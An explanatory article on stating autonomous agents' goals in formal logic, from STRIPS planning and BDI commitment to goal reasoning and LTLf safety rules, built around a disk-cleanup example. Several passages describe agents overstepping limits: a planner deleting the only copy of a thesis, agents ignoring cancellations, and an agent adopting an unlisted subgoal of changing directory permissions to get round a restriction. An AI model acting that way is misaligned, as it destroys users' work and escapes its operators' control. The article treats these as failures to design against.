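# Specifying an autonomous agent's goals in logic: how declarative specifications constrain behaviour and where they fail

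## What it means to state an agent's goal in logic

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Researchers disagree about the details of the definition, but *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* notes that many expect an agent both to react to its environment and to take initiative without a user's prompting. One way to give an agent a goal is to write it as a formula in a logical language, with rules exact enough that a program can work out whether the formula is true in a given situation. A specification is a formal statement of what an agent must achieve, maintain or avoid. A goal is declarative when it describes the desired condition and leaves the choice of actions to the agent.

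The approach goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that some strategy will achieve its goal. Their logic, the situation calculus, attaches to each statement the situation in which it holds. A year later, *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues published in 1998, took its way of representing actions from STRIPS and became the usual file format for planning problems.

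### States, actions and plans

A planner works on a world model, a formal description of the present state, the available actions and their effects. The building block is the fluent, a fact about the world that actions can make true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and any fluent outside the set counts as false. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the standard definition of a STRIPS planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

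- F is a finite set of fluents.
- I ⊆ F is the initial state, the fluents true at the start.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- G ⊆ F is the goal, the fluents that must be true at the end.

Each action a has three lists of fluents. The precondition list Pre(a) names what must be true before the action can happen, the add list Add(a) names what the action makes true, and the delete list Del(a) names what it makes false. The effect of doing a in state s is then

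δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), if Pre(a) ⊆ s; otherwise undefined.

To apply an action, the planner checks its preconditions, removes the fluents on its delete list, adds those on its add list and leaves all others unchanged. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in order from the initial state I and that ends in a state containing every fluent in the goal G.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green stated the results of actions as ordinary logical axioms, so it needed extra axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of the boxes when the robot rolls across the room. Fikes and Nilsson replaced those extra axioms with a convention that the description of an action names only what changes, and everything else is copied unchanged into the next state. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they called this the "STRIPS assumption" and judged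 it arguably their key technical contribution. It greatly reduces proof search, but it also turns a short list of effects into a very strong claim, since the list now implies something about every fluent in the model.

The original program allowed richer goals than a set of fluents. "Push a box to place b" became the formula ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which is true when at least one box, no matter which, is at b. A theorem prover checked whether the formula followed from the current world model. The set-based version above is a simplification, but it illustrates most of what matters about goals.

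### A disk at 94%

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni imagined a softbot, a software robot, whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but the user then finds that it deleted irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape. Suppose the disk holds 100 GB and is 94% full. Its contents include a 6 GB thesis folder with no backup, 3 GB of cache (temporary files that programs can rebuild) and 3 GB of old logs. The agent can delete any of these three items but nothing else.

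STRIPS has no arithmetic, so the model needs one fluent for each level of disk use that can occur: used-94, used-91, used-88, used-85 and used-82. The fluents thesis, cache and logs are true while those files are on the disk. Two more, thesis-backed-up and below-90, complete the set F. The initial state is I = {thesis, cache, logs, used-94}. Because thesis-backed-up is not in I, it is false. The goal is G = {below-90}.

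How full a deletion leaves the disk depends on how full it was before, so each deletion needs a separate action for each starting level at which it can happen. That makes eleven actions, of which three matter here:

| Action | Pre | Add | Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete-thesis-at-94 | thesis, used-94 | used-88, below-90 | thesis, used-94 |
| delete-cache-at-94 | cache, used-94 | used-91 | cache, used-94 |
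| delete-logs-at-91 | logs, used-91 | used-88, below-90 | logs, used-91 |

Deleting the cache leads to the state {thesis, logs, used-91}, which does not yet satisfy the goal. Deleting the logs next leads to {thesis, used-88, below-90}, which satisfies it. The single action delete-thesis-at-94 also satisfies the goal, leading from I to {cache, logs, used-88, below-90}. Both plans leave the disk 88% full, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the one that deletes the thesis.

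The planner made no error. The preconditions held, it computed the new state correctly, the new state contains everything in G, and no shorter plan exists. The model also included the fact that the thesis had no backup, but nothing in G depends on the thesis or its backup.

A planner with no preference for short plans could still delete the thesis. Thirteen action sequences satisfy this goal, counting those that delete more than they need to, and eleven of them delete the thesis, so a planner that picked one at random would delete it about 85% of the time. The user assumed the thesis would survive, but a planner has no access to such assumptions unless someone writes them down, either fluent by fluent or through some general protection for facts that the goal leaves out.

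### What a sound planner guarantees

Planning researchers call a planner sound when every plan it returns solves the problem it was given. This guarantee covers only the model, and extending it to the disk takes a further argument, which Vladimir Lifschitz supplied in the 1980s. Fikes and Nilsson later conceded that, until then, their own account of why facts stay true when an action's description doesn't mention them had been "vague and flawed". Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, have since rebuilt Lifschitz's theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically.

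The theorem has two conditions. First, every fact in the initial model must be true of the actual starting state, and every fluent the model omits must be false. Second, each action description must be accurate. Whenever the preconditions hold, the agent must be able to carry out the action, which must make the added facts true and the deleted facts false (a fact on both lists ends up true) and leave all other facts unchanged. If both conditions are met, the agent can carry out any action sequence the model accepts, and the resulting state will match the one the model predicts. If the predicted state contains G, the goal holds in the world.

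The exact guarantee is that the goal holds at the end if the world model is correct. According to Weld and Etzioni, correctness in classical planning usually means that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent causes change, and that every action is indivisible and has fully predictable effects. These are strong assumptions, and Fikes and Nilsson's robot often ended up in states that its planner had not predicted, because of faults in its world model, its machinery or both.

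Suppose that they all hold in the disk example. The theorem then covers the whole predicted state, not only the part that G mentions, so it guarantees the loss of the thesis as firmly as the 88%. Abdulaziz and Lammich also supply a verified plan checker, which steps through a plan, tests each precondition and compares the final state with the goal. A checker of this kind would reject the plan that deletes only the cache, since that leaves the disk at 91%, and would accept the plan that deletes only the thesis. Neither condition of the theorem refers to the person who wrote G or to what that person intended.

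### Goals, constraints and norms

Changing the goal to G = {below-90, thesis} makes the shortest plan delete the cache and the logs instead of the folder. But a goal in this format applies only to the last state. If the agent had two more actions, one that moves the thesis to a stranger's file-sharing site and one that fetches it back, a plan that used both would satisfy the goal just as well as a plan that never touched the folder.

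To exclude that, the user needs a constraint, which rules out every action sequence in which the forbidden thing happens at any point, whatever the final state. The crude way to impose one in STRIPS is to remove actions from A. Removing the three versions of delete-thesis leaves two of the thirteen plans, and neither deletes the folder. Constraints can also take priority over goals. Weld and Etzioni have their constraints override direct orders, so a softbot that can reduce disk use only by deleting valuable files should refuse the request. If a hard constraint blocks every route to the goal, the planner returns no plan.

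Treating a rule as a constraint that the agent can never break sometimes gives the wrong result. Suppose an office forbids deleting more than 5 GB of someone's files without asking the owner first. As a constraint, this rule leaves the agent waiting for an answer while the disk fills up and the mail server stops. People can break most office rules, sometimes with good reason, and the breach then has consequences. For example, the agent might owe the owner an immediate explanation, or the administrator might withdraw the agent's permissions. A rule that obliges, forbids or permits, and that an agent can violate, is called a norm.

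A sequence of actions that breaks a constraint does not count as a plan, whereas one that breaks a norm is still a plan but is also a violation. To express a norm, the formal language therefore has to allow "the rule is in force" and "the agent breaks the rule" to be true together, which neither the set G nor a trimmed set of actions can express. A designer should choose between a constraint and a norm by considering what ought to happen when following the rule would require a large sacrifice. A constraint seems right to cautious administrators and most thesis writers for the only copy of a thesis, but it probably isn't right for the office rule.

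### Why not just write a procedure?

Most system administrators would do this job with a script that empties the cache and then deletes the old logs, rather than with a planner. On the disk described above, the script does better than the planner did. It reaches 88% without deleting the thesis, because the administrator chose the steps with a sense of which files matter.

De Boer and colleagues call a goal like the script's a goal-to-do, meaning a sequence of actions or a plan, and contrast it with a goal-to-be, the end condition itself. Many languages for programming agents offer only goals-to-do. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey, describes one class of these languages, in which the agent carries out predefined plans on the assumption that a fully executed plan has accomplished its goal. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the notions around which these agents are organised.)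 But a plan can finish without achieving its goal, or run when the goal has already been met. If a user downloads a 4 GB film while the script is running, the script ends with the disk at 92% and nothing detects the failure. If another user has already cleared out 10 GB of video, the disk is at 84% before the script starts, and the script deletes the cache and the logs anyway.

*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, lists what an agent cannot check when it has a procedure for reaching a goal but no condition that defines it: whether the goal has been achieved, whether it has become impossible, and whether it interferes with another goal. The disk example can illustrate interference. Suppose an auditor wants the old logs kept and the student wants the thesis kept. Together with the original instruction, this makes the goal {below-90,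 thesis, logs}. The model has only eight reachable states, one for each combination of the three items, so a planner can check them all and find that none satisfies the goal. With the thesis and the logs both in place, the lowest disk usage the agent can reach is 91%. The agent can report this conflict before it deletes any files. A stated goal also helps a human reviewer. In the original problem, G has one entry, and anyone who reads it can see that the thesis isn't included.

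An agent can also keep a declarative goal when a particular plan fails. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, a hungry cat plans to reach food on a table by way of a chair. Someone moves the chair once the cat is on it, so the cat plans a new route along a shelf, finds food there, and eats it without going on to the table. If the person had moved the food instead, the cat would have completed its plan and still been hungry. The cat can handle both cases correctly only by testing the condition "at food".

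This freedom to find new means can also lead to harm. Suppose the agent, working from the original goal, has deleted the cache and then finds that another program has locked the logs. The script would stop with an error at 91%. The planner would search for another way to make below-90 true, and the only one left is to delete the thesis.

Procedures also save time, and the agent platforms that Winikoff and colleagues surveyed had adopted them to avoid lengthy deliberation in environments that change quickly. A stored set of plans also gives some assurance that the agent has a way to pursue the goal, whereas a condition alone might be something the agent can't bring about, such as "it stops raining". Winikoff and colleagues propose combining the two, so that each goal has a condition to achieve, a set of plans for achieving it, and a second condition under which the agent should give up.

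## How an agent adopts, keeps and drops goals

A planner takes its goal as given and finishes once it returns a plan. An agent that runs for days also needs rules for adopting goals, keeping them through setbacks and dropping them, because new requests arrive, other people change the disk while it is working, and some goals turn out to be unreachable. These rules shape its behaviour about as much as the goal formula does.

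### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention account describes an agent by three kinds of internal state. Beliefs are its information about the world, desires are the conditions it wants to bring about, and intentions are the ones it has settled on and is working towards. Rao and Georgeff (1995) call these the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. In a program, each is a data structure, so "the agent believes that the disk is 94% full" means that its database contains or implies that statement.

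The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions play roles in an agent's reasoning that desires don't, and Cohen and Levesque tried to capture his account in a logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). An agent that intends to do something has to find a way to do it. It also has to rule out later intentions that conflict with the first. For example, someone with a single egg who intends to hard-boil it shouldn't also intend to make an omelette. Finally, the agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and tries again when they fail. Desires don't impose these requirements, so a person can want both egg dishes without being irrational.

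### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque build intention out of belief and choice. At any moment some futures are compatible with the agent's beliefs, and from these it picks the ones it is aiming for. A condition is a goal if it holds in every future the agent has picked. Their central definition is the persistent goal:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

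Here LATER p means that p is false now and true at some later time, □ means "always", and BEFORE(a, b) means that b does not come true until a has. Clause by clause, for an agent x:

- In every future that x has chosen, p is false now and becomes true later.
- x believes that p is false now.
- x will not give up this goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

The persistence clause only specifies when the agent may not drop the goal. The requirement to drop it comes from the opening clause, combined with the rule that the agent chooses only among futures it believes possible. Once the agent believes that the disk is below 90%, it can no longer choose a future in which the condition is still false now, so it drops the goal. It also drops the goal when it believes that the condition will never hold.

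Cohen and Levesque motivate this account with the example of a household robot, Willie. When its owner asks for a beer, the first version agrees but then does something else. After the manufacturer makes it more committed, it delivers a beer even though the owner has cancelled the request. After another repair, it fetches the last bottle in the house, smashes it on purpose and leaves. Willie explains that its specification lets it drop a commitment that has become impossible, as this one did when the bottle broke.

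That defence works only if persistence is the whole specification. Under the full definition, while the agent has the goal, every future it has chosen includes a delivered beer. None of those futures can include smashing the last bottle, because then there would be no beer to deliver.

To handle an owner who says "never mind", Cohen and Levesque also define a relativised persistent goal, which carries a reason q. The agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. In the disk example, q might be "the user still wants the space". Reasons matter even more for subgoals. Suppose the agent has adopted "the cache is gone" as a persistent goal with no reason attached, and a user then clears out 10 GB of video, which brings disk usage down to 84%. The agent drops the goal below-90 but stays committed to deleting the cache, because the cache is still there and can still be deleted.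 Attaching the reason to the subgoal only partly fixes this, because it allows the agent to drop the subgoal but doesn't require it to.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it from goals and beliefs, and they picture time as a tree that branches wherever events could go differently. Their logic leaves the degree of commitment open, so a designer can choose among three strategies:

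- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also gives up once it no longer believes the intention achievable.
- An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

Now give all three the intention below-90, and let the user clear out the 10 GB of video before they have deleted anything. All three stop, blind commitment included, provided that they look at the disk again. What releases them is the belief that the disk is below 90%, and the fact alone does nothing. An agent that read the disk usage at nine o'clock and never reads it again goes on deleting files under any of the strategies. The strategies come apart in other circumstances:

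| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frees 10 GB, agent notices | stops | stops | stops |
| User frees 10 GB, agent doesn't notice | continues | continues | continues |
| Logs locked and thesis off limits, so 91% is the best possible | continues | stops | stops |
| User cancels the request at 94% | continues | continues | stops, if the cancellation removes the goal |

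The open-minded agent stops at 91% because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals it believes are possible. Designers should probably worry most about cancellation. A user can't call off a single-minded agent just by changing their mind. Open-minded commitment makes cancelling possible, but someone still has to write the code that deletes a goal when the user says "never mind".

Commitment also matters when goals differ in rank. *Rational Agents* (Khan, 2018) compares two designs for an agent with prioritised goals. The "optimizing" agent revises its intentions whenever a better combination becomes available, whereas the "committed" agent keeps its intentions even if it could now pursue a more important goal that conflicts with them. Suppose that preserving the old logs for an auditor ranks above freeing space, but the agent has decided to delete the logs because it believes they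 are already corrupt. If it then learns that they are intact, the optimizing agent switches to preserving them, while the committed agent still deletes them.

### The dentist

A patient who has a tooth filled, believing that it will hurt, intends the filling but, by Bratman's tests, doesn't intend the pain. She isn't looking for ways to get hurt, she will happily accept an anaesthetic, and she won't ask the dentist to try again if the drilling turns out to be painless. Similarly, an agent that deletes a cache may know that every program will start slowly the next morning without intending the slowness. If it did intend the slowness, it would have a reason to step in when the programs started quickly.

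A logic can easily mistakenly treat an expected side effect as a goal. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent chooses among the futures it believes possible. If a dental patient wants a filling and believes that every future with a filling also includes pain, then pain occurs in every future she chooses and counts as a goal. Cohen and Levesque respond that the pain need not be a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. If the dentist mentions an anaesthetic, the patient comes to believe that a painless filling is possible and drops the pain as a goal, although she believes neither that it has happened nor that it never will.

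But the escape works only if her beliefs actually change. If a patient keeps believing, until the drill starts, that fillings hurt, then she will feel pain in every future she has chosen, she believes that she isn't in pain yet, and she doesn't drop the "goal" before she feels the pain. All three clauses hold, so the definition counts the pain as the same kind of goal as the filling.

Rao and Georgeff instead weaken the link between goals and beliefs. Every tree of futures that the patient believes possible must contain a goal tree, but she may also have goal trees that correspond to nothing she believes. If one of these includes a painless filling, pain is not a goal, however firmly she believes that fillings hurt, because a goal must hold in all her goal trees. This blocks the inference more reliably, but it represents her goals partly by situations that she thinks can't arise. It doesn't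 block purely logical consequences, so a patient who intends a filling and a polish still intends a filling.

An agent that foresees the slow morning but doesn't intend it will still cause it. Whether the difference between foreseeing and intending matters morally is a separate question, which the doctrine of double effect addresses.

### GOAL, a language with two databases

These logics describe ideal agents, and for years no agent programming language had a counterpart to their goals. de Boer and colleagues designed GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language) to supply one. A GOAL agent keeps a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, two sets of formulas in the same logic, which have to obey these rules at every moment:

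- Σ is consistent.
- Σ does not already imply any goal in Γ.
- Each goal in Γ is consistent on its own.
- If a goal in Γ logically implies another formula, and that formula is consistent and Σ doesn't imply it, then it belongs to Γ as well.

The disk agent starts with used-94 in Σ and below-90 in Γ. When the user removes the video and the agent records the new reading, Σ implies below-90, so the agent must remove below-90 from Γ at once. An instruction such as "if below-90 is a goal, delete the cache" then no longer applies, and the agent keeps no commitment to the deletion. By default the agent follows blind commitment, which means it drops a goal only when the goal is achieved. Programmers can write the other strategies with an explicit action for dropping goals.

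Goals need not be consistent with each other. An agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, because it can reach them one after the other and the language doesn't merge them into a single impossible goal. Beliefs don't generate goals by themselves. A new goal enters Γ only if the agent adopts it with a built-in action or a single goal already in Γ logically implies it. In the dentist example, an agent that has the goal of getting a filling and believes that fillings hurt therefore doesn't acquire the goal of being in pain.

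Under these rules, "keep the thesis" can't be a goal on its own, because the agent correctly believes that the thesis is already on the disk. The joint goal below-90 ∧ thesis is allowed. But it implies below-90, which the agent doesn't yet believe, so below-90 enters Γ as a separate goal while "thesis" stays out. If the program contains the instruction "if below-90 is a goal, delete the largest folder", nothing in the two databases prevents the agent from following it. Once the thesis is deleted, Σ no longer implies that it exists, so "thesis" becomes a goal for the first time, but the agent can no longer achieve it.

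### Kinds of goal

The trouble is that GOAL's goals are all achievement goals, conditions to reach and then forget. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, collect the other kinds that agent languages use. They define a goal as a preferred course of events that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Effort is what separates a goal from a specification that an engineer uses only to check a finished program. Each kind then has a pattern in linear temporal logic, in which ◇ means "eventually", □ "always" and U "until":

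| Goal | Pattern | Disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | ◇φ | get usage below 90% |
| Maintenance | □φ | keep the thesis on the disk |
| Perform | ◇done(a) | run the backup program |
| Query | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | find out whether the logs are locked |

B stands for "the agent believes". A perform goal, or goal-to-do, is a goal to carry out an action, so running the backup program satisfies it even if the tape comes out blank.

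A maintenance goal has a weaker, reactive form, □(¬φ → ◇φ), which allows φ to become false as long as the agent eventually makes it true again. This form suits a limit on disk usage, which can rise to 92% overnight without harm. It is the wrong form for protecting the only copy of a thesis, because once that copy is lost, the agent has nothing to restore it from.

Real requests often mix these kinds. In an example from Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, a personal assistant has to book a meeting. As an achievement goal, the job is done once the meeting is in everyone's calendar, and the assistant takes no interest if a key participant then drops out. What the user wants is

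◇(meetingScheduled ∧ (participantsAvailable U meetingOccurs)),

that is, get the meeting scheduled and then keep the participants available until it takes place. Another request is not to book travel until someone has approved the budget, (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved. It needs a companion goal to book the travel, since an assistant that never books anything keeps the restriction perfectly.

Existing agent platforms can't pursue arbitrary temporal formulas, so Dastani and colleagues translate each pattern into two operations that many platforms support. A(φ) means achieve φ, and M(φ, τ) means maintain φ until τ. For the meeting, the agent sets the temporal goal aside and adopts A(meetingScheduled ∧ participantsAvailable). Once it believes this has succeeded, it adopts M(participantsAvailable, meetingOccurs).

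They show that the resulting behaviour satisfies the formula, assuming that A always eventually succeeds and that M never lets its condition lapse. These are strong assumptions, and they fit the paper's own example badly, because the assistant was supposed to find a new time if somebody became unavailable, and M by assumption covers only the case in which nobody does.

### The life of a goal

An agent with several goals can't work on all of them at once. In the scheme that van Riemsdijk and colleagues abstract from existing platforms, a new goal starts suspended. The agent activates it when it has the resources, then makes and executes plans for it. It may suspend the goal again if something more urgent turns up, and it drops the goal when it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

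*An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) gives a much more detailed account, with exact rules for moving a goal between states such as pending, active and suspended, and for aborting it. It covers both achievement and maintenance goals, and what happens to the subgoals of a plan in progress.

To resume a suspended plan safely, an agent has to test again whether the conditions for the remaining steps still hold. Suppose a disk agent copies a student's thesis to tape so that it can delete the folder, but an urgent request makes it suspend the job before the deletion. The student may write another chapter before the agent resumes. If the agent then goes straight to the deletion, it deletes the only copy of that chapter.

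A maintenance goal can also determine whether an agent keeps pursuing its other goals. In an example from *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022), a Mars rover should always keep enough charge to get back to base. If it predicts that finishing an experiment will drain the battery too far, it should suspend or abort the experiment. The paper's method estimates how complete each goal is from the resources used and the effects produced, so a rover choosing between two experiments can favour the one that is nearly finished. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the rover's figures for what each plan consumes.

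### Agents that formulate their own goals

So far, a user or programmer has supplied the goals. Goal reasoning is the study of agents that also choose and change their own. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes this as useful when the operator is out of reach for long stretches, and when nobody can say in advance which goal is right for every situation that might come up. If someone could, the agent would only need to look up the right goal.

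Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory uses a simple model called goal-driven autonomy. The planner returns a plan and, for each action in it, an expectation about the state that should result. The agent then repeats four steps as it acts:

1. Discrepancy detection. It compares what it observes after an action with the expectation. The disk agent has deleted the cache and expects usage of 91%, but reads 95%.
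2. Explanation generation. It looks for a cause of the mismatch, here perhaps a program that is writing large files.
3. Goal formulation. From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state it generates a new goal, such as stopping that program.
4. Goal management. It adds the new goal to the pending ones, revises the set if necessary, and selects the goal that goes to the planner next.

The group tested the model on a small unmanned submarine in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle had to reach a start location, survey a region as if searching for mines, and return to its launch point. During the survey it met a simulated surface vessel. When the agent detected only engine noise, it registered a discrepancy, explained it as a vessel in range, and carried on. When it detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile and formulated a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point.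 It resumed the survey when the pings stopped. The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water, three of which had a hostile vessel.

The agent made no mistakes in these trials, but they were easy. The designers had already written the rule that pings call for a retreat, so the trials show only that the agent can detect a surprise, explain it and apply the right rule, not that it can come up with a sensible goal when no rule fits. The water was also calm, and the sonar contacts were simulated, even in the bay.

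The group's air combat simulations provide somewhat better evidence that changing goals helps at all. A goal-reasoning controller for drone wingmen fought 200 engagements against a controller written with the help of former fighter pilots, winning 165 and losing 5. It also did significantly better than versions of itself with one component, such as the goal manager, simplified.

### Where a restriction on goals can go

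Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". Suppose that the program filling the disk is an overnight simulation whose results the student needs for the thesis. The administrator wants to ensure that the agent never destroys users' work. Such a restriction fits naturally in three places in the loop.

When formulating goals, the agent can refuse to generate any outside an approved list. This filter doesn't check the explanation behind a goal. "Stop a runaway program" would surely be on the list, so the filter would allow that goal even if the agent had mistaken a simulation for a runaway program. The filter also doesn't apply to goals that an operator supplies directly, since the agent doesn't formulate those.

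A check at selection applies to every pending goal, whatever its origin, and can compare them. It might detect that stopping the program conflicts with a goal to have the simulation results ready by morning. However, it doesn't cover how the agent pursues a goal. Below-90 is an acceptable goal, but an agent pursuing only that goal deleted the thesis. The check also goes out of date when the agent suspends a goal, unless it runs again when the agent resumes the goal.

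The means to a goal first become visible during planning. A planner can reject any plan whose predicted states lack the thesis or the simulation results, whichever goal the plan serves. This check covers the most cases of the three, but it works only if the model predicts correctly and there is a complete plan to inspect. Many belief-desire-intention agents have no complete plan at that point because, as Harland and colleagues describe, the steps of a plan can themselves be goals, for which the agent picks further plans later. When the check runs, the plan may contain only the step "make the logs deletable".

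Subgoals that an agent adopts for itself are hard to restrict by name. An administrator might forbid the goal of gaining administrator rights, but an agent that needs to delete locked logs could adopt the unlisted goal of making them deletable and find a plan that changes the permissions on the whole directory. A list of permitted subgoals would block harmless steps that nobody thought to include. Restricting subgoals is harder still when agents built on language models keep their goals as to-do items in ordinary English, because an item such as "sort out the log situation" has to be interpreted before it can be checked.

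Restricting conditions is better than listing goals, and every subgoal should inherit the restriction. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, by Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, provides a structure for this. It represents each goal g as a node ⟨C, X, x, o⟩, where C is a set of constraints, X the possible ways to achieve the goal, x the way chosen so far and o the stage the goal has reached. C separates constraints that came from outside, such as from an operator, from those the agent added itself. As the agent works from a broad goal down to executable steps, the constraints at each level limit the choices at the next. The constraint "No user loses work" would then apply to the plan for making logs deletable, even if nobody had foreseen that plan.

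Two of the responses that Roberts and colleagues allow when something goes wrong can leave gaps in the operator's constraints. First, the agent can abandon a goal in favour of a newly formulated one. The constraints belong to the old goal's node, so a designer has to make sure that the operator's constraints carry over. Second, the agent can adjust its own expectations. In their example, a current pushes a robot off its preferred path, and the robot can widen the path it expects to follow so that later deviations no longer count as notable. Roberts and colleagues treat the preferred path as a soft constraint, which the robot should satisfy if it can, and the outer boundary of the area as a hard one. If the agent may relax soft constraints by itself, any restriction that matters has to be a hard constraint.

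## Goals and prohibitions that cover the whole course of action

Suppose an administrator gives the disk agent a rule: never delete the thesis before backing it up. The agent also gets two new actions. One copies the thesis folder to tape, and the other undeletes a folder, provided that nothing has overwritten it in the meantime. Compare two plans:

- Plan A: back up the thesis, then delete it.
- Plan B: delete the thesis, undelete it, back it up, then delete it again.

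Both plans end with the disk at 88%, the thesis deleted from it and a copy on tape. But plan B breaks the rule at its first step, and until the agent undeletes the folder, any program that writes to the disk could permanently destroy the thesis. A STRIPS goal is a condition on the final state, which is the same for both plans, so no choice of G allows plan A but rules out plan B.

A designer could get around this by defining a fluent called no-breach and including it in G. The fluent starts out true, and any deletion without a backup makes it permanently false, so the last state shows whether the rule was ever broken. Doing this by hand for every rule is tedious and easy to get wrong. The alternative is to write the rule in a temporal logic and have a program work out what must be recorded.

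### Linear temporal logic

The previous section borrowed a few patterns from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas describe a trace π₀, π₁, π₂, …, where πᵢ is the set of fluents that are true at step i. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, give the standard definition, which builds everything from two temporal operators:

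- Xφ ("next φ") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

A fluent is true at step i if it belongs to πᵢ, and "not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, abbreviates true U φ, and "always φ", written □φ, abbreviates ¬◇¬φ. (Many papers write F for ◇ and G for □.) A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

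LTL traces are infinite, which suits a mail server that runs continuously better than a disk clean-up that ends. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi proposed LTLf, which has the same formulas but uses finite traces. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) explains that φ U ψ then requires ψ to come true by the last step, and that "next φ" is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step.

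The same formula can mean different things on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇below-90 allows the disk to fill up any number of times, as long as usage always drops below 90% again later. On a finite trace, ◇below-90 must also hold at the last step, where "eventually" can only mean "now". So □◇below-90 is true exactly when usage is below 90% at the end, which is the ordinary STRIPS goal.

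### Safety and liveness

A safety property, such as □thesis, requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows in a finite part of the trace, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property, such as ◇below-90, requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite beginning of an infinite trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can refute it. On a finite trace, a failure of ◇below-90 becomes visible only once the agent has stopped.

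An agent that never acts satisfies the backup rule, along with most other prohibitions. A specification therefore usually needs both liveness properties, which require the agent to get work done, and safety properties, which limit how it does that work.

The operator U mixes the two kinds. An obvious first attempt at the backup rule is

thesis U thesis-backed-up,

but this also requires that a backup happens eventually. An agent that deletes the cache and the logs and never touches the thesis would violate it. The travel rule in the previous section, (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved, strictly speaking has the same feature, since it is false if nobody ever approves the budget. To express the prohibition alone, the formula needs a second option:

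(thesis U thesis-backed-up) ∨ □thesis.

In words, the thesis stays on the disk until there is a backup, or it stays there throughout. This is a pure safety property.

### From the formula to a three-state automaton

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence of inputs if it ends in one of them. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that takes states of the world as inputs and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

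The backup rule holds now if the backup already exists, or if the thesis is on the disk and the rule holds from the next step on. So after each step, what remains to be satisfied is either nothing, the original rule, or something impossible. The automaton for the rule has one state for each of these three cases.

| Automaton state | Backup exists | Thesis on disk, no backup | No thesis, no backup | Accepting? |
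|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | go to released | stay | go to violated | yes |
| released | stay | stay | stay | yes |
| violated | stay | stay | stay | no |

Current tools work in much the same way. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes ltlfsynt, a program in which each automaton state is a formula representing what remains to be satisfied.

Plan A produces three states of the world. In the first, the thesis is on the disk without a backup, so the automaton stays in *waiting*. It moves to *released* after the backup and stays there when the agent deletes the folder, so it accepts the plan. Under plan B the automaton also starts in *waiting*, but the first deletion leaves no thesis and no backup, which moves it to *violated*. The next three actions change the world but not the automaton's state, so it rejects plan B even though the world ends up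 in the same state as under plan A.

### Searching the world and the automaton together

A planner can apply the automaton during its search by searching over pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the world and q is a state of the automaton. Each action changes s as before, and the automaton then moves according to the new s. The planner succeeds when s contains G and q is accepting. It discards any pair in which q is *violated*, along with every plan that would continue from there. This is better than running only complete plans through the automaton, because eleven of the thirteen plans in the original disk problem delete the thesis, and a planner might produce many of these before it found a good one.

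With G = {below-90}, the search begins at 94% in *waiting*. Deleting the thesis leads to *violated*, so the planner drops that branch immediately. The other possible first actions are deleting the cache, deleting the logs and backing up the thesis, none of which brings the disk below 90%. Three plans succeed at the second step. Two of them delete the cache and the logs, in either order, and the third backs up the thesis and then deletes it. The one-action plan that caused the trouble earlier is no longer a candidate. (If the administrator also wants the folder to stay on the disk, the rule should be □thesis.)

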